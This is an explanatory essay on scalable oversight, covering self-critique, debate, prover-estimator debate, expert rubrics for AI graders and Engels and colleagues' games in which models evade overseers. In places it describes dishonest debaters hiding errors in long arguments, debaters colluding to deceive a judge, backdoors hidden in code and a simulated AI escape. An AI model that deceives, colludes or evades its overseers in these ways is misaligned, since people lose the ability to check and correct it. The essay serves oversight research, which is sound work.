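*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people judging an AI system that is usually right, and finds that giving them meaningful help is difficult. One possible reason is that when most answers are right, a critic can cause more mistakes than it prevents. If 95 of a system's 100 answers are right, a judge who accepts them all makes five mistakes. If a critic exposes all five errors but also persuades her to reject ten correct answers, she makes ten mistakes.

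The best available critic may be the model itself. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model could gain from judging its own answers to puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the answers it had judged correct.

Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small model, solved 31.0% of the puzzles at first. Training on its own verdicts raised this to 40.7%, or 44.8% with the most successful variation, while training on the true answers raised it to 53.3%. The larger 12B model did almost as well when trained on its own verdicts and allowed to revise answers it had judged wrong (52.8%) as when trained on the true answers (53.6%). The smallest model barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%.

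A model's own criticism can be nearly as useful as an answer key if the model already understands the task fairly well. But evaluators usually want a critic for tasks it understands less well. Qi and colleagues conclude that a model's own feedback may bring out hidden abilities but doesn't reliably teach it to solve much harder problems.

### Debate

A persuasive AI system can mislead a less knowledgeable judge. In a debate, the judge also hears from an equally capable system that is rewarded for proving the first one wrong.

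*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One system writes the code, and another claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it line by line. The second disputes a line that relies on a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company is running a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version in a minute without understanding the program.

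Two 2024 studies, by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, had language models debate in front of weaker judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that both found that interacting with a stronger system can make a judge more accurate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see "some positive signs" in this research, but note that the judges have mostly been language models too.

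Engels and colleagues followed Kenton's design with a wider range of models. Two debaters argued opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and a judge who couldn't read the article the question was about picked a winner. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. One would hope for this result when a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions. On a fourth set, of yes-or-no questions, greater ability made hardly any difference for judges or debaters.

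These debates only work if the debaters compete. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. Some false answers may also be easier to defend than the true ones, even when both debaters try their hardest.

### An error that nobody can find

A deeper problem with debate is that a dishonest debater can give a long argument for a false conclusion that the honest debater knows contains a mistake but can't find. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

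Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two enormous secret primes. Both debaters, Alice and Bob, can quickly find out with a standard test that x isn't prime. Alice still claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor x to say which. If he guesses a range, Alice divides it into smaller ranges and makes the same claim about each.

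The judge could avoid this problem by running the test herself, but most questions have no such test. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and she has time to check ten. If one step is wrong and nobody knows which, she has a 1% chance of finding it. The other 99% of the time she sees ten correct steps, just as she would if the whole argument were sound. Bob can insist that there is an error somewhere, but if he were dishonest, he could say the same about a sound argument.

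This problem came up in earlier experiments in which people debated physics questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues think debaters in some settings are likely to end up arguing this way.

One remedy is to make Alice write out her whole argument in advance, in steps that a person could check, so that Bob can go through it. For the program, she would have to document how and why every piece of code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this is often impractical. An AI system's own reasoning may be short, while a version that people could follow is too long for the system to feasibly produce.

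### Putting odds on each step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, which gives Bob an easier job. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only estimates how likely each is to be true, instead of having to pick out the false one. Alice then chooses an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she chose until they reach one a person can judge. Alice gains points for spotting an error in Bob's estimates and loses points for getting its direction wrong.

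Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, and a person checks the claim. She gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing by hiding the error. If she had known where the error was, Bob could have worked it out too, with somewhat more computing than she used.

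An honest Alice does better. If Bob gives low odds to claims she knows are true, she can point to one and a person will eventually confirm it. Later rounds are worth more points, so the gain more than makes up for anything she lost earlier.

The guarantee for honest arguments depends on two assumptions, one of which is that Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly. A system that has learned a pattern from millions of medical records may not be able to do this, because it might be right about a drug without having a chain of reasons it could defend.

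Her argument must also be stable, which means that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Let ε be the largest chance that any one part is wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. At least ten of those 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of losing its majority, even if the errors tend to occur together. A proof with 40 steps that must all be right has ρ = 40, so if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof could have up to a 40% chance of failing.

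The protocol saves a lot of work compared with reading the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts. It should therefore help more with a question about medical evidence than with a 200-page proof. Alice also has to divide each claim into very few parts, because the bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

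If Alice's argument is true but unstable, the protocol rejects it. This mistake is safer than accepting unstable arguments, because a dishonest argument of the same form would look identical. But it means the protocol would give an evaluator a better lower bound than upper bound on the system's ability.

These results are mathematical and concern idealised debaters, and they assume that people judge the smallest claims correctly. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since fixed.

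### What a rubric carries over

Before the test, experts can write a rubric describing a good answer, instead of helping a weak judge during the test. An AI grader can then apply the rubric to thousands of answers.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe one way to build an AI grader from expert judgments. They show senior experts some AI-written answers, ask them to explain their verdicts in detail, and turn the recurring reasons into criteria. Other experts use the criteria to label a set of answers, taking a majority vote when they can't agree. Engineers then adjust the AI grader to match those labels as closely as possible.

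They tried this on AI-written news. Two experts who used the criteria agreed reasonably well about the quality of the sources, scoring 0.83 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The grader's agreement with the experts' consensus was measured by F1, a different scale that runs from 0 to 1, and its scores were 0.81 and 0.97. For neutrality, the experts' agreement was 0.72 and the grader's F1 was 0.86.

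A high F1 score, which combines precision and recall, doesn't necessarily show that a grader can tell good answers from bad ones. If 95% of answers deserved to pass, a grader that passed everything would score 0.97. Goldfarb and colleagues also report that, on every measure of source quality, their grader clearly beat leading models that weren't given the experts' criteria, which is better evidence. But they work for or with Forum AI, a company that builds such graders, and they don't publish their test sets, so that developers can't train for them.

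A rubric can be more reliable than the expert who wrote it. Psychologists have found since the 1950s that simple rules often beat the unstructured judgment of clinicians, and an expert using a rubric checks for the same things every time. With a rubric, an evaluator who knows nothing about journalism can apply some of the expert's knowledge.

A judge who relies on an expert's rubric can't use it to recognize merits the expert never thought of. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives points for following the established treatment and for mentioning its usual side effects. A system that recommends a better but unfamiliar drug would lose points on both.

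Criteria about reasoning should last longer than criteria about conclusions. The question "Does the evidence support the claim?" applies to any drug, but the grader still has to answer it without the rubric's help. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research showing that experts' intuitions are trustworthy in fields with regular patterns where they have had long practice with feedback. Nobody has had such practice judging answers better than any expert's.

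### Grading without an answer key

AI graders become much less accurate without a reference answer or a good rubric. The best judges of solar-cell questions agreed only moderately with the ground truth when they had no answer key, and most of the answers that UQ's strictest validator accepted were wrong.

Asking a grader several times can help. Qi and colleagues had their model judge each answer repeatedly and kept only the answers on which a large enough share of its verdicts agreed. The remaining verdicts became more accurate as they raised the required share. This is a sensible way to choose training examples, since one can discard the doubtful cases and still have plenty left.

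Discarding doubtful cases is a less satisfactory way to evaluate a system, because those cases are probably the hard ones. The evaluator may end up measuring the system on questions that the grader finds easy. Repeating the grading also can't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time.

### As the gap grows

A method that works when the judge is slightly weaker than the system might fail when the judge is much weaker. Engels and colleagues tried to predict how quickly oversight fails as this gap grows. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and a system trying to get past it, and gave every model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. They then fitted lines relating those ratings to the models' general ability, as measured by a public leaderboard where people vote on models' answers.

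The table gives the predicted success rates when the system is 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help find the one impostor among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

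At this gap, debate barely improves the judge's accuracy over guessing. Its success rate is far higher than those of the other games because a judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time, while a random player in the other games would almost never win.

These rates already allow for intermediate overseers, where a trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so whether this helps depends on the game. Suppose overseer and system have even chances when their general ability is equal, and each point of general ability adds one point to their ratings in the game. By the Elo formula, overseeing a system 400 points stronger in one step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game instead favours the overseer by 400 points at equal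 ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps 58%. Intermediate overseers can therefore help only when the game already favours the overseer.

The exact figures aren't very reliable. The 10.0% for backdoors is hard to reconcile with the games, in which even the strongest attackers did little better than 50% against the weakest overseers. It probably depends on extending the fitted lines to stronger attackers than any that were tested. More capable attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to notice. In the wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped, and its stories repeated certain details, such as a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma who appeared in 12% of them.

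The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and they role-played deception only because they were prompted to. Still, the general trend is plausible. In all four games, the predicted success rate mostly falls as the gap widens, and for debate it levels off near 50%, the same as guessing.

### Making a judge weaker

In all these experiments, the researchers needed to know the right answers to score the results. Bowman and colleagues had answer keys, Qi and colleagues had puzzles with exact solutions, and Engels and colleagues knew which debater was right. So they imitated a superhuman system by using judges who lacked something, such as an article, an expert's training or enough time to read a story.

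A judge like this has advantages that she would lose with a system more capable than any human. Even if she hasn't read the story, she knows what a story is and what sort of fact she is missing. When the assistant offers a quotation, she can find it in the text and understand it. Someone judging a new mathematical idea, or a treatment that works by an unknown mechanism, may not know what to ask for.

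Cotra saw this difficulty in 2021 and said she was very unsure what to do about it. Her best answer was that if the same tools help weaker judges across many fields and levels of ability, they shouldn't suddenly stop working when a model goes from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. That argument seems right for small steps but applies much less to a system that is far ahead, and Engels and colleagues' results suggest that the size of the gap matters a lot.

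Researchers could extend these experiments in fields where a computer can check the answer. For example, they could take an AI-written proof that Lean has accepted, translate it faithfully into prose, and put a false step into half the copies. Two AI systems would then debate whether a copy was sound, and mathematicians who couldn't have found the proof themselves would judge the debate. The researchers would know which copies were sound without being better at mathematics than the AI. As with planted security flaws, though, they could plant only the kinds of error they had thought of.
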